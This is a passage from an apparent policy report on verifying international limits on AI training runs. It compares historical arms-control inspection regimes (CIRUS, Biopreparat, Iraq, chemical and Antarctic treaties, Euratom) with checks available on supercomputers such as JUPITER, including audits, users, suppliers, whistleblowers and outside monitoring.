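In April 1956 Canada agreed to give India a research reactor as development aid. The reactor, known as CIRUS, stood at Trombay, near Mumbai. According to *CIRUS Reactor* (1956), an archive's summary of the agreement, India would use the reactor only for peaceful purposes and provide the site, labour and local materials, while Canada would cover the outside costs of designing and manufacturing it. The United States supplied heavy water, which lets a reactor run on natural uranium. Both Canada and the United States attached only weak safeguards, according to the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011).

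A reactor that burns uranium also makes plutonium. Its operator can extract the plutonium by treating the used fuel chemically, then put it into new fuel or a bomb. India had an extraction plant at Trombay too, and on 18 May 1974 it exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from CIRUS. India called the explosion peaceful, but the Carnegie Endowment (2006) notes that India has since admitted testing a weapon design.

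At the time, India denied that it had broken its word. The heavy-water contract limited India to "research into and the use of atomic energy for peaceful purposes". The State Department (1970) argued in a telegram to its embassy in New Delhi that a peaceful nuclear explosive was technically indistinguishable from a weapon, so using CIRUS plutonium in one would violate the contract. The United States told India so that year. According to the National Security Archive, India held that "any peaceful purposes" included explosions. On the day of the test, Schneider (1974) reported in *Indian Nuclear Explosion*, a cable to the US ambassador, that India still rejected the American reading. He had also checked whether Indian officials had lied about their plans, and found that they had said only that studies were under way.

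Foreign governments had several warnings. Firstpost reports that Canadian inspectors who visited the reactor in June 1968 were worried by data suggesting that India was moving towards a nuclear device. About two years later India stopped releasing statistics on its plutonium production, and Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, told India not to use Canadian plutonium in any explosive. According to Schneider, Canada's Atomic Energy Control Board thought in 1972 that India could easily divert enough material for a first device and write it off as scrap or processing losses. But American analysts, who had no firm evidence of a decision, put the odds that India had decided to test at "roughly even".

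None of this gave Canada or the United States a way to stop the work. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India after the test, when India already had the plutonium and the knowledge. Mazer (2016) concludes in *The Evolution of Canadian Agreements for Co-Operation in Nuclear Weapons and Technology* that the test revealed "the inadequacy of moral suasion".

The Indian case shows the need for precise wording as well as inspection. Even inspectors living at Trombay would have had to decide whether a peaceful nuclear explosion counted as a peaceful purpose. A rule that allowed AI training for "open science" would lead to the same kind of dispute over what the term covers.

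### Biopreparat: a treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. Britain's draft also banned research and provided for on-site verification, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), testimony to the US Congress. A country that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

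The convention defines the forbidden activity by purpose. A laboratory may keep dangerous germs in types and quantities it can justify for protective or other peaceful purposes, such as making a vaccine. An outsider therefore needs to know why the laboratory is growing them.

The Soviet government set up Biopreparat in the early 1970s. CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, calls it "an ostensibly civilian organization" that managed a secret project to engineer disease strains that had never existed in nature. The phrase comes from CISSM's description of a history of the programme by Leitenberg and Zilinskas. Biopreparat also did civilian work, including making vaccines. A foreign scientist could have met its vaccine researchers, read their papers and found nothing false in them. The official with an accurate list of a supercomputer's protein and rainfall projects is in much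 the same position.

Western governments learned most of what they knew about the programme from Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad and defected to Britain in 1989. American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991 under a special arrangement with the Soviet government. Their hosts denied any offensive work and restricted what they could see, but the visitors left more suspicious than when they arrived. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, seventeen years after the convention took effect.

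Later visits never included the military laboratories. Leitenberg and Zilinskas, quoted in FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, write that outsiders still don't know what has happened inside three Ministry of Defence facilities. Access to the civilian organisation was useful, but the state could keep its most sensitive work at sites that were closed to visitors.

Inspectors might not have caught the programme even if the convention had provided for them. A fermenter, the tank in which a laboratory grows microbes, can make a vaccine one month and a weapon the next, and staff can sterilise it before a visit. The convention's members negotiated an inspection protocol from 1995 to 2001, but the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would miss cheats while exposing commercial and defence secrets. The same objection to inspecting supercomputers would be serious,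 because a computer is also easy to clear before a visit. But there are far fewer large AI machines than laboratories with fermenters, and a machine with thousands of chips is hard to hide, so inspectors would at least know which buildings to visit.

### Iraq: inspections that were too far apart

Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that checks nuclear material. Iraq's main research centre was at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. In *Iraq's fulfillment of UNSCR 687 (1991)*, Iraq's National Monitoring Directorate (1997) counts 127 kg of uranium in fresh and used fuel for two research reactors there. The IAEA had inspected all of it before 1991.

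Only the highly enriched part of this uranium, in which most of the atoms were the explosive isotope uranium-235, was suitable for a weapon. It probably came to around 40 kg. The IAEA treats 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a country might make its first bomb.

After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq ordered a crash programme to turn the inspected fuel into a weapon. Technicians were to cut up the fuel, dissolve it, extract the uranium and convert it to metal while another team finished the weapon's design. Iraq aimed to finish by about April 1991. According to the Washington Institute's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapons Program* (1998), the project could have produced one or two weapons, but no sooner than 1991.

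IAEA inspectors visited about twice a year. In November 1990, with Iraq's crash programme under way, they checked the fuel and found none missing. At the usual interval, they would have returned around May 1991, a month after Iraq's target date. Iraq could therefore have taken the fuel the day after the November inspection and had several months to work on it before the next inspection.

According to IAEA training material, nuclear inspections aim for "timely detection" of diversion and deterrence through the risk of early detection. To decide what is timely, the agency estimates how long a country would need to turn each kind of material into a weapon component. Its estimates are 7 to 10 days for highly enriched uranium metal, one to three weeks for pure uranium compounds and one to three months for uranium in used fuel. It therefore aims to detect diversion within one month for unused material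 and three months for used fuel. The agency visited Iraq less often than either goal would suggest, probably in part because the unused fuel there contained less than one significant quantity.

The Gulf War began on 17 January 1991, and bombing stopped the programme and badly damaged Tuwaitha. Inspectors returned that May and quickly found most of the safeguarded material, according to the IAEA Bulletin (1992). Iraqi staff had moved the used highly enriched fuel off the site at the height of the bombing and buried it in pits on farmland, which they readily showed to the inspectors. The last of the fuel was flown out of Iraq in February 1994, according to Takats. Foreign governments learned about the crash programme only in August 1995, after Hussein Kamel, the general who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, defected.

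The inspections were too slow to prevent a weapon. But without the war, the next one would probably have revealed that fuel was missing, and other governments would have known that Iraq had broken the agreement.

Iraq also misused the inspected facilities on a much smaller scale. FAS's *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons* reports that Iraqi scientists irradiated material in a Tuwaitha research reactor and recovered about five grams of plutonium from it in three batches. That was about a thousandth of what a bomb needs, but it is the closest Iraqi parallel to misusing a supercomputer, because the scientists diverted some of the reactor's working time. Before the war, the IAEA had called Iraq's respect for its safeguards "exemplary" (Hymans 2014). Afterwards, the IAEA's Board of Governors concluded that Iraq had not complied with its agreement.

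After the war the Security Council gave the inspectors much wider powers. They could interview staff, search records and arrive without notice. Iraq's National Monitoring Directorate counted more than 1,000 monitoring inspections between August 1994 and September 1997, most of them unannounced. Documents were especially valuable. Iraq described its Al Atheer site as a materials production centre until inspectors obtained papers showing that its real purpose was nuclear weapons. But Iraq had just lost a war, and no host would agree to such powers in ordinary negotiations over a research computer.

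### Safeguards that check the state's own accounts

Iraq's safeguards agreement followed INFCIRC/153, a model that the IAEA had drawn up in the early 1970s for countries without nuclear weapons. Paragraph 7 of the model requires each state to set up a national system to account for its nuclear material. The IAEA then verifies the system's findings, and its work must include "independent measurements and observations".

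An IAEA article explains that a national organisation should lay the foundations for the international checks as far as possible. This division of labour is practical because the agency couldn't afford to count every fuel rod in the world, and the people who run a reactor know best what is in it. The agency doesn't have to take their word for it, because operators must keep accounting and operating records, which inspectors compare with what they count, weigh and sample themselves.

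The comparison uses a simple sum:

unaccounted material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − measured closing stock

The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) calls nuclear material accountancy a cornerstone of safeguards. Suppose a research centre starts the year with 30 kg of uranium, receives 10 kg and ships out 5 kg. It should have 35 kg. If inspectors measure 34.9 kg, 0.1 kg is unaccounted for, and the agency works out whether measurement error could explain it. Between visits, seals and cameras help show whether anyone has moved the material.

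Many research reactors also serve visiting university scientists, who use the neutrons to study materials. The reactors' managers review these scientists' proposals much as a supercomputing centre reviews those of its users. Inspectors check the fuel and the operator's records, rather than the visitors' names and projects, because the operator controls the fuel.

North Korea shows how independent measurement can catch a state that submits false figures. In 1992 it told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors took samples at the Yongbyon nuclear centre, and radioactive decay in the samples indicated that plutonium had been separated several times over several years. The agency asked to examine two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The inspectors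 had found the discrepancy, but they couldn't force their way into the sites or recover the plutonium.

Accounting for declared material could also miss undeclared facilities. Iraq had built enrichment plants in buildings that it never declared, and the IAEA acknowledges that its system had focused mainly on what states declared. In March 1995, its board reiterated that inspectors should verify the "correctness and completeness" of a state's declarations (IAEA 2013), meaning that they contain no false entries and leave nothing out. In 1997, the board approved a model for an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places in countries that accept it.

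These powers grew after failures. In *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, Fischer, a former senior official of the agency, observes that governments with advanced nuclear industries limited the IAEA's involvement when things went well and accepted a larger role for it when they went badly. An AI agreement might follow the same course, with weak checks on research machines until somebody misused one.

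### One small facility for the most dangerous chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has the closest equivalent to a permitted-use tier. Its Schedule 1 lists the most dangerous chemicals, including sarin, VX and mustard gas. Countries may still make small amounts for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection. Armies, for example, need the gas to test gas masks properly.

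Most of this production has to happen at a "single small-scale facility" that the government approves. The British one is at Porton Down, a defence laboratory that the government owns and runs. The convention therefore lets the state make nerve agent in its own military research centre, but under tight physical limits:

| Subject | Limit |
|---|---|
| Schedule 1 chemicals a country may hold at any time | 1 tonne |
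| Schedule 1 chemicals a country may acquire in a year | 1 tonne |
| Largest reaction vessel at the facility | 100 litres |
| All vessels larger than 5 litres, combined | 500 litres |
| Production lines | No continuous operation |

The limits on equipment are particularly useful because a laboratory with five 100-litre vessels can't quickly make an arsenal, whatever its director intends. If the rule limited only quantity, inspectors would have to catch every extra kilogram. A government that wanted hundreds of tonnes would have to install larger equipment or build another plant, and inspectors could see either change.

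The government must describe a new facility to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which runs the inspections, at least 180 days before the facility starts work. Each year it reports how much it made, what it used the chemicals for and what it plans to make next. Inspectors visit the site and may install monitoring instruments. They mainly check the declared quantities, and in particular that the country's total stays below one tonne.

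The convention makes exceptions for smaller-scale production. A government may approve one other site to make up to 10 kg a year for protective purposes, and other laboratories to make up to 10 kg a year each for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals. A laboratory that makes less than 100 grams a year for those civilian purposes doesn't have to declare it. An AI agreement could likewise set lighter requirements for smaller machines.

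The arrangement works only for facilities that inspectors know about. After the poisoning of a former Russian intelligence officer in Salisbury in March 2018, Britain accused Russia of producing and stockpiling small quantities of Novichok nerve agents within the previous decade. Russia denied it. If Britain was right, Russia had a secret supply while inspectors were checking its declared facilities and confirming the destruction of its declared stockpile.

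Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can request a short-notice "challenge inspection" of any place in another member state. The other state has no right to refuse, although it may limit access to protect secrets. No country has ever requested one, seemingly because accusing another government is politically risky. Inspectors have instead relied almost entirely on routine visits.

### Any station, at any time

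The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 reserves the continent for peaceful purposes. Governments own nearly all the research stations there, and armed forces run or supply some of them, which the treaty permits if the work is scientific or otherwise peaceful. The state that owns a station therefore decides who works there and what the station is for, as it would at a national laboratory.

Article VII of the Antarctic Treaty lets each country with a vote in the treaty's meetings appoint its own citizens as observers. They have complete freedom of access at any time to all areas of Antarctica, including every station, its equipment, and ships and aircraft that are loading or unloading. Countries must also give advance notice of their expeditions, their occupied stations, and any military personnel or equipment they bring.

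Visits don't need an international agency's approval, and the host can't object to an observer's nationality. The United States and the Soviet Union both accepted these terms at the height of the Cold War, when neither would let the other inspect its territory. Countries have carried out dozens of inspections since the early 1960s without finding a serious military breach.

That record is encouraging, but the treaty has never faced a hard test, because Antarctica is a poor place for a weapons programme and a country with military secrets can keep them at home. Visits are also short and expensive, and observers often give the station notice because they need an aircraft or a ship to get there.

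The treaty's original inspection right also mainly let observers look at things, which suits a ban on missiles and military bases because observers can recognise them. The environmental protocol that members adopted in 1991 gave observers access to the records it requires stations to keep, because a short visit can't show how a station has managed its waste all year. Observers in JUPITER's machine room would similarly see only the hardware, and would need records to learn anything about the jobs it runs.

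### Exemptions for defence

The nuclear powers wrote much lighter rules for themselves. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections only in countries without nuclear weapons. In *Safeguards*, an article based on a talk, Fischer asks what nation in its right mind would inflict safeguards on itself, and notes that the nuclear-weapon states have accepted them voluntarily.

These voluntary offers differ in breadth. The United States offered all its nuclear facilities except those with "direct national security significance", and it decides which those are. Britain made a similar offer. France, Russia and China each chose which material or facilities to offer. The IAEA selects only a few of the sites on offer, because it has limited money and a weapon state doesn't need to divert civilian uranium to get its first bomb. The United States can also take a facility off its list.

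Countries without nuclear weapons have an exemption as well. Under paragraph 14 of INFCIRC/153, a state may withdraw nuclear material from safeguards for a military use that doesn't involve explosives, such as fuel for a submarine. The state has to notify the IAEA, agree on arrangements with it and promise not to use the material in a weapon. But while the material is in the submarine, inspectors can't track it in the normal way.

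Western Europe tried a more ambitious approach in 1957 with the Euratom Treaty. Under Article 86, the European Atomic Energy Community owns "special fissile materials", which include plutonium and enriched uranium. Article 87 gives member states, companies and individuals an unlimited right to use the materials they have lawfully obtained. So a power company may hold and burn fuel that legally belongs to the Community.

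Euratom is a rare example of an international body with a direct legal claim on the staff who run a facility. Article 81 of its treaty gives inspectors access at all times to all places and data, and to all people whose work involves nuclear material. If an operator refuses access, the European Commission can ask the president of the EU's Court of Justice for an order. For a violation, the Commission can take away the material or place the company under outside administration for up to four months.

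But Article 84 exempts defence material from Euratom safeguards while a country is specially processing it for that purpose, and afterwards if the country keeps it in a military establishment. Euratom's basic test is also whether users keep to their declared use, so a state with a weapons programme can comply by declaring the programme. France, a founding member, tested its first nuclear weapon in 1960.

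EuroHPC's ownership of JUPITER has a similar weakness, because Germany can use its national share without EuroHPC's review. Euratom's history suggests that a European body can own an asset for decades while a national government controls its most sensitive uses.

### How a computer differs from a reactor

| Facility | Change needed for a forbidden use | Evidence that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Research reactor | A separate plant to extract plutonium | Missing fuel, plutonium, waste |
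| Small chemical facility | Larger vessels, or a second site, for a large stockpile | Chemicals and residues |
| Antarctic station | Weapons or military equipment | The equipment itself |
| Public AI supercomputer | New software and data | Logs, saved files and electricity records, if the operator keeps them |

CIRUS didn't need rebuilding either, because it made plutonium whatever India planned to do with it. The decisive step came later, in a separate chemical plant that an American satellite photographed in February 1966, eight years before India's nuclear test. A host can use a finished AI model without a second plant, so inspectors who missed the training on JUPITER would have no later industrial stage to watch.

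A larger difference is that a training run removes no material that inspectors could later find missing. If Iraq had taken its reactor fuel, the uranium would still have been missing in May, but JUPITER would have the same chips after a forbidden training run as before. Inspectors could do a calculation like the one for uranium, subtracting recorded jobs, repairs and idle time from the machine's capacity. JUPITER's 5,884 nodes provide about 51.5 million node-hours a year, and a 14-day run on the whole machine would use about 2 million of them, or 4%. Repairs and gaps between jobs could easily account for that much, and every figure except the capacity would come from the operator.

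Even if the node-hour accounts balanced perfectly, they would show only how long the machine had worked. An inspector tracking uranium can often ignore its purpose, because 25 kg in the wrong place is a problem whatever the reason. An inspector counting node-hours would also need to know what the computing was for, just as an inspector at a Biopreparat laboratory needed to know what a fermenter was for. The useful evidence would be documents, records and people who know the purpose of the work, which is the kind of evidence that exposed Al Atheer.

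The outside users make inspection harder and concealment somewhat riskier. A supercomputer may run hundreds of projects, some with company secrets or patients' data, so an inspector couldn't simply open every file. The state could also hide a prohibited job among the users' jobs. But a biologist whose jobs suddenly stop on JUPITER will ask why, whereas nobody outside the Iraqi state was waiting for the fuel at Tuwaitha.

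Because of these differences, nuclear accounting can't be copied directly, but other parts of the treaties transfer better. A limit on chips could work like the Chemical Weapons Convention's limits on vessels. A facility with fewer than 900 chips of JUPITER's generation couldn't reach 10^25 FLOP within a year at the utilisation assumed earlier, even if its director were dishonest. However, such a limit would exclude JUPITER, Isambard-AI and most of the other machines that scientists want to keep, so these would need closer checks instead.

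Iraq's timetable supports continuous monitoring of a machine like JUPITER, because the time between inspections has to be shorter than the time the host would need to finish the forbidden work. Delay would also be a bigger problem than with uranium, because the evidence could disappear before the next visit.

The experience with INFCIRC/153 suggests that an agreement can use the operator's own records if inspectors have an independent way to test them, as they did when samples contradicted North Korea's figures. For a computer, inspectors would need measurements that the host couldn't easily rewrite. They would also need access to its administrators, similar to the access that Euratom inspectors have under Article 81. Whether measurements like these exist for AI training is a technical question that can't be settled by looking at older treaties.

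The overall effect of inspection is harder to judge. Dozens of countries have run research reactors under safeguards for decades with no known diversion. Inspection probably deterred some of them, but many never wanted a bomb, and any diversion that nobody discovered would be missing from the record. The cases suggest that a host with a strong motive can break an unverified promise at little risk, and that frequent independent checks on the facility make violations riskier but don't rule them out.

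The exemptions may matter more than any inspection rule. If negotiators copied the American nuclear offer, the United States could list Solstice as a science machine, accept inspectors, and then take it off the list for national-security reasons before starting a forbidden run. However well the inspectors had done their work, they could have no access when the training began. Advance notice of the removal wouldn't prevent this unless the agreement's training limit still applied to the machine afterwards.

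## Can anything short of inspection hold the host to the permitted uses?

Governments accept inspectors reluctantly, so negotiators might prefer to rely on people who already have some view of the machine. Auditors examine its accounts, other bodies may own part of it, researchers queue for time on it, and foreign companies supply its parts. Any of them might notice something odd if the host state secretly trained a forbidden model. This would help another government only if the information reached it in time and the host could not lawfully block it.

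One hypothetical case can test all these checks. A German ministry uses all of JUPITER for 14 days, or half of it for 28, to train a 10^25 FLOP model that an AI agreement forbids. Germany stays within its share of the computing time for the year, and the ministry gives the project a harmless name.

### EuroHPC's auditors and co-owners

Existing checks on the host are strongest for EuroHPC machines, because an outside body owns at least part of each one. A federal laboratory such as Oak Ridge has no foreign co-owner.

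Article 10 of the Council of the European Union's 2021 regulation requires EuroHPC to sign a hosting agreement with the operator before starting to buy a machine. The agreement must require a certified audit procedure that covers the machine's running costs and "the access times of the users". The operator must also give EuroHPC's Governing Board an audit report and usage figures for each financial year by the following 31 January. EU law governs the agreement, and the EU's Court of Justice has jurisdiction over disputes about it.

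Germany can't remove these duties by changing its own law. The audit clauses also aren't limited to the EU's share, so the board may well learn how many hours Germany used. But the mandatory audit covers hours, and the regulation doesn't require anyone to certify what the machine computed. Germany's half of JUPITER is about 25.7 million node-hours a year. The ministry's run would use about 2 million of them, or 8%, so an honest audit would find nothing wrong.

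The report would also come too late to stop the run. If the run ended in mid-January, its hours would first appear in a report due more than twelve months later.

Article 28 goes further than the yearly report. Contracts made under the regulation must allow the European Commission, EuroHPC, the EU's Court of Auditors, its anti-fraud office and its public prosecutor to carry out audits and on-the-spot checks within their powers. EU officials could visit Jülich and ask for records, but their purpose would be to protect the EU's money. They would have a clear reason to investigate if the ministry had taken the EU's hours and recorded them as Germany's. They would have less reason to investigate a run in Germany's own share, because it would cost the EU nothing.

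The Court is similarly constrained. EuroHPC could sue the operator for breaking the hosting agreement, but the agreement wouldn't contain the AI treaty's training limit unless someone had added it. EuroHPC could add such a limit to future agreements, and the Court could then enforce it. That would help, but someone would still have to measure the training run. Germany could also invoke Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets a member state withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. The Court can review such a claim, but probably not within weeks.

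The newer rules for AI gigafactories give the EU more say over the site but less information about the host. Article 12b(17) of the Council of the European Union's 2026 regulation requires hosting agreements to provide for "effective and proportionate scrutiny and control" by the Union. But the yearly audit report has to cover only the Union's access time. A state's separate agreement with EuroHPC must include some reporting and audit requirements, but the regulation doesn't specify them.

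Under Article 12b(18), each gigafactory also has a public governance body, made up of the Commission and the states that fund the site. This body must approve any "significant change in the strategic purpose" in advance. That clause would probably apply if a gigafactory became a weapons laboratory, but it is unlikely to apply to our ministry's training run, because the regulation defines a gigafactory as a facility for developing and running very large AI models. The host would also have a seat on the body, and if no other state had contributed money, the host and the Commission would be the only members.

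The scrutiny clause exists to protect the Union's "strategic assets, interests, autonomy or security", partly against outsiders, which would include a Chinese or American official checking for a treaty breach. Some non-EU countries, such as Norway and the United Kingdom, take part in EuroHPC and have a representative on its board, but the United States and China don't. EuroHPC must also keep information confidential if releasing it could damage its members' interests.

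EU citizens and residents can request documents that EuroHPC JU holds, but it must refuse under the EU's transparency law if disclosure would undermine defence or public security. Its public list of 549 documents reveals a lot about purchases, budgets and the EU's own computing time. The newest entries, up to November 2026, include decisions on which large projects will receive time, but no operator's audit report.

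### Users who lose their time

Displaced researchers would react much faster than an auditor. If the ministry took all of JUPITER for two weeks, other users' jobs would stop within hours, including those of foreign teams that EuroHPC had given time. The researchers would write to the helpdesk, then to EuroHPC, and probably to colleagues at home. Another government could hear about the interruption in the same week without spies.

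EuroHPC might not learn much from news of an interruption, because supercomputers also stop for repairs, upgrades and benchmark runs. The operator could announce a hardware test and give users the lost hours back later. EuroHPC's hosting agreement sets a quality of service for users, so EuroHPC could demand an explanation for a long interruption, but it would be relying on the operator's answer.

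If the ministry used only Germany's half of the machine for 28 days, EuroHPC's users could carry on as normal, and any complaints would go to German bodies.

Negotiators could strengthen this check by requiring that outside users get most of a listed machine. Suppose foreign and domestic researchers were guaranteed 90% of JUPITER, the proportion promised at Georgia Tech. The remaining tenth could still reach 10^25 FLOP in 139 days, but to go faster the host would have to take time from people it didn't control. Germany would lose a lot of its own research time under such a guarantee, so it might refuse.

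### Chips, spare parts and repairs

JUPITER and Isambard-AI both use chips from NVIDIA, an American company that must follow US export law. This gives the United States some leverage over Germany and the United Kingdom, since it could stop deliveries of new chips, spare parts and software updates. Suppliers often maintain the machines they build. The contract for LUMI-AI, a new EuroHPC machine, for example, covers hardware and software maintenance, according to EuroHPC JU's list.

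Large training runs strain hardware. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips, and attributed most of them to hardware. At the same rate, a 14-day run on the whole of JUPITER would have about 160 interruptions. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) identifies the need for hands-on maintenance as the main obstacle to training large models in an underwater data centre. At Jülich, a supplier's engineers might notice an unusual number of failures.

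The engineers might also notice nothing. Meta's software handled nearly all its interruptions with little human help, and a host could leave broken nodes idle until a two-week run had finished. Parts also fail during ordinary scientific work, so even an engineer who replaced fifty chips would learn only that the machine had been used heavily.

Suppliers can use their leverage mainly to punish a host after someone else has discovered a prohibited run. This is slow because installed chips keep working without new deliveries. When the United States blocked Intel's chips for Tianhe-2, the machine kept operating, and by 2018 China had upgraded it with its own accelerators.

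Hosts can also lawfully reduce the leverage by storing spare parts, training their own repair staff or choosing other suppliers. Under the Council of the European Union's 2026 regulation, EuroHPC's machines should rely "as far as possible on a European supply chain", and China's LineShine already uses a Chinese processor. Suppliers have less leverage over the United States because its main chip designers are American.

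### Courts, parliaments and the exclusions in AI law

Unlike suppliers, domestic institutions can force a government to answer questions. Germany's federal audit office examines federal spending, and its parliament can set up a committee of inquiry. Either might uncover the ministry's run if it knew what to look for. But a run on a machine the government has already bought creates no large new bill to attract attention. A member of parliament who learned about the run in a closed session would also not be allowed to tell foreign governments about it.

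A biologist could perhaps go to court over her lost computing time. She normally couldn't sue over the AI agreement, because it would create duties between states, unless the German parliament had given her that right. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires every member to make the forbidden activities a crime in its own law. With a similar rule for AI training, a prosecutor could act, and an administrator at Jülich could cite the law when refusing an order. This would be only a partial remedy, because the prosecutor would still be an official of the host state.

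Europe's existing AI laws mostly do not cover security work. The EU AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, "regardless of the type of entity carrying ...", according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*. The ministry could therefore have a civilian research centre do the work without the Act applying.

The exception covers only models used "exclusively" for the exempt purposes, so if the ministry also lent its model to hospitals, the Act could apply to that use. A legal analysis on Verfassungsblog argues that EU case law and other statutes might narrow the exception, and that national security is hard to separate from public security. Those arguments would matter in a lawsuit, but someone who knew about the model would have to bring it.

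The AI Act doesn't prevent Germany from signing an international agreement that limits military training runs, but Germany couldn't expect the Act to enforce it. *Recital 24*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, says one reason for the Act's defence exclusion is that public international law governs defence policy. An AI agreement between states would be part of that law.

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, has drawn up an AI convention with even wider exclusions. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The convention takes effect after five ratifications, including three by Council of Europe members, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*.

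Countries need not apply the Council of Europe's AI convention to activities that protect their national-security interests, and it does not cover national defence at all. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the security clause a "blanket exemption". SecurityWeek quotes Francesca Fanucci, a legal expert at the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, as saying that the convention's broad wording and many caveats raise serious questions about whether anyone can enforce it effectively.

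The ministry might not need to cite security. The convention also excludes research and development on AI systems that aren't yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law (European Commission, 2025). A model still in training would usually fit that description. Neither law is designed for arms control or limits the size of a training run, so a court would have little to enforce even without the exclusions.

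### People who know the purpose

The staff who train the model would know much more than an auditor or a displaced user. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists the people likely to know about an undeclared use of a known computer, including the AI researchers and engineers, the officials who gave the orders, the cluster's managers and anyone who falsified evidence. By the paper's count, developers credited 287 contributors for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini.

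A secret project could be much smaller than these. Commercial developers credit people who worked on many parts of a model, but a ministry might follow a published method and skip most product work. If the ministry only adapted an existing model such as DeepSeek-R1, a few engineers might be enough. Baker and colleagues also expect that automating AI engineering will reduce the number of people involved.

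Potential whistleblowers need a safe way to talk. Ordinary encrypted messages may not protect someone whose computer or office the host is watching. Baker and colleagues suggest that relevant employees regularly visit an office secured by the side doing the checking, all for the same length of time, so that the host can't tell who reported something. This arrangement would need the host's agreement and comes close to inspecting the operator.

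Scher and colleagues hope that some people would report a secret run because they themselves feared the AI. They also consider financial rewards, but warn that these might look like paying citizens to betray their country. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), world leaders could publicly declare that taking part in forbidden work is a serious offence, even when a superior orders it. The declaration would help staff who otherwise had no rule to cite.

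Without such a programme, an administrator at Jülich would depend on German law for protection. Germany's 2023 whistleblower act doesn't protect reports that concern national security. Under the criminal code, facts that breach international arms limits aren't state secrets if Germany is hiding the breach from its treaty partners, but it's unclear whether a court would treat an AI agreement as an arms limit. If it did, the administrator might be able to tell a newspaper. Telling an embassy would be riskier, because the code still punishes anyone who passes such a fact to a foreign power and thereby seriously endangers Germany's external security.

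Germany has punished this kind of disclosure before. In 1931 a court sentenced the editor Carl von Ossietzky to 18 months in prison because his magazine had written about secret military aviation, which the Treaty of Versailles banned. But the article had already appeared. A host can punish people severely for speaking out, but it can't be certain that everyone will stay silent.

### Watching from outside

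A foreign government could also monitor the host independently. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for finding hidden facilities, of which six include satellite surveillance and five include power monitoring. The difficulty with JUPITER is learning what it is doing, since its address is already public.

Satellite images are a poor way to check whether a host keeps to the permitted uses. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), they can show a new data centre under construction but are unlikely to distinguish AI centres from others. Thermal images may show that a centre is in use, because chips that run and need cooling all day keep its temperature within a narrow range. At Jülich, where demand for the supercomputer is already high, they would confirm that it was busy but not show what it was being used for.

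Electricity use is only slightly more informative. JUPITER drew about 16 megawatts in its benchmark run. If the ministry's run drew the same amount and ordinary science jobs averaged 80% of it, the ministry's run would add about 3 megawatts, but so could a demanding climate simulation. A foreign government would also need to get the figures from the operator or a German electricity company, and Germany could restrict them. Meters close to the chips could give more detail, but installing them would be a form of inspection.

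Intelligence agencies have other methods, such as recruiting an engineer or breaking into the operator's network. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that intelligence agencies have helped the IAEA identify undeclared nuclear sites. They could work without Germany's cooperation, although Germany could lawfully arrest their agents and secure its computers. Smaller countries would have to trust a stronger country's findings. If an agency refused to reveal its source and Germany denied the finding, other governments would be in the same position as they were over the Chinese supercomputing centres.

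### What the checks add up to

| Check | What it could reveal | How soon | Who learns first | Can the host lawfully stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroHPC audit | Hours used, perhaps a project name | 1 to 13 months | Governing Board | Partly, by claiming essential security interests |
| Gigafactory governance body | A major change of purpose | Before the change | Commission and funding states | No, but one training run may not count |
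| Displaced users | Lost computing time | Hours or days | Operator, then colleagues | Yes, by staying within its share |
| Suppliers | Unusual repairs or orders | Weeks or months | The company | Largely, with its own parts and staff |
| Parliament, courts and auditors | The purpose, if they know to ask | Months or years | Domestic officials | Often, through secrecy rules |
| Whistleblowers | The purpose and the orders | Unpredictable | Whomever they trust | It can punish many disclosures |
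| Satellites and power data | A busy machine | Days | Foreign agencies; electricity company | Only the power data |
| Foreign intelligence | Possibly the purpose | Unpredictable | One foreign government | It can arrest agents |

The best argument for these checks is that a host that avoids one often has to rely on more people to stay silent or believe a false explanation, and those people could set off another check. To avoid complaints from EuroHPC's users, the ministry would stay within Germany's share. The operator would then record the ministry's hours under some project name, which the officials who distribute German computing time would have to accept. Researchers who had wanted those hours might later ask what the project had published.

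A simple formula shows why numbers matter. If each of n people has the same independent chance p of exposing the run within a year, then:

chance of exposure = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each person had a 1% chance of exposing the run, the chance of exposure would be 18% with 20 people, 63% with 100, and 94% with a team as large as GPT-4's. These probabilities are only illustrations. The ministry would choose loyal people and watch them, which might reduce the chance per person to 0.1%. A group of 20 would then have about a 2% chance of exposing the run.

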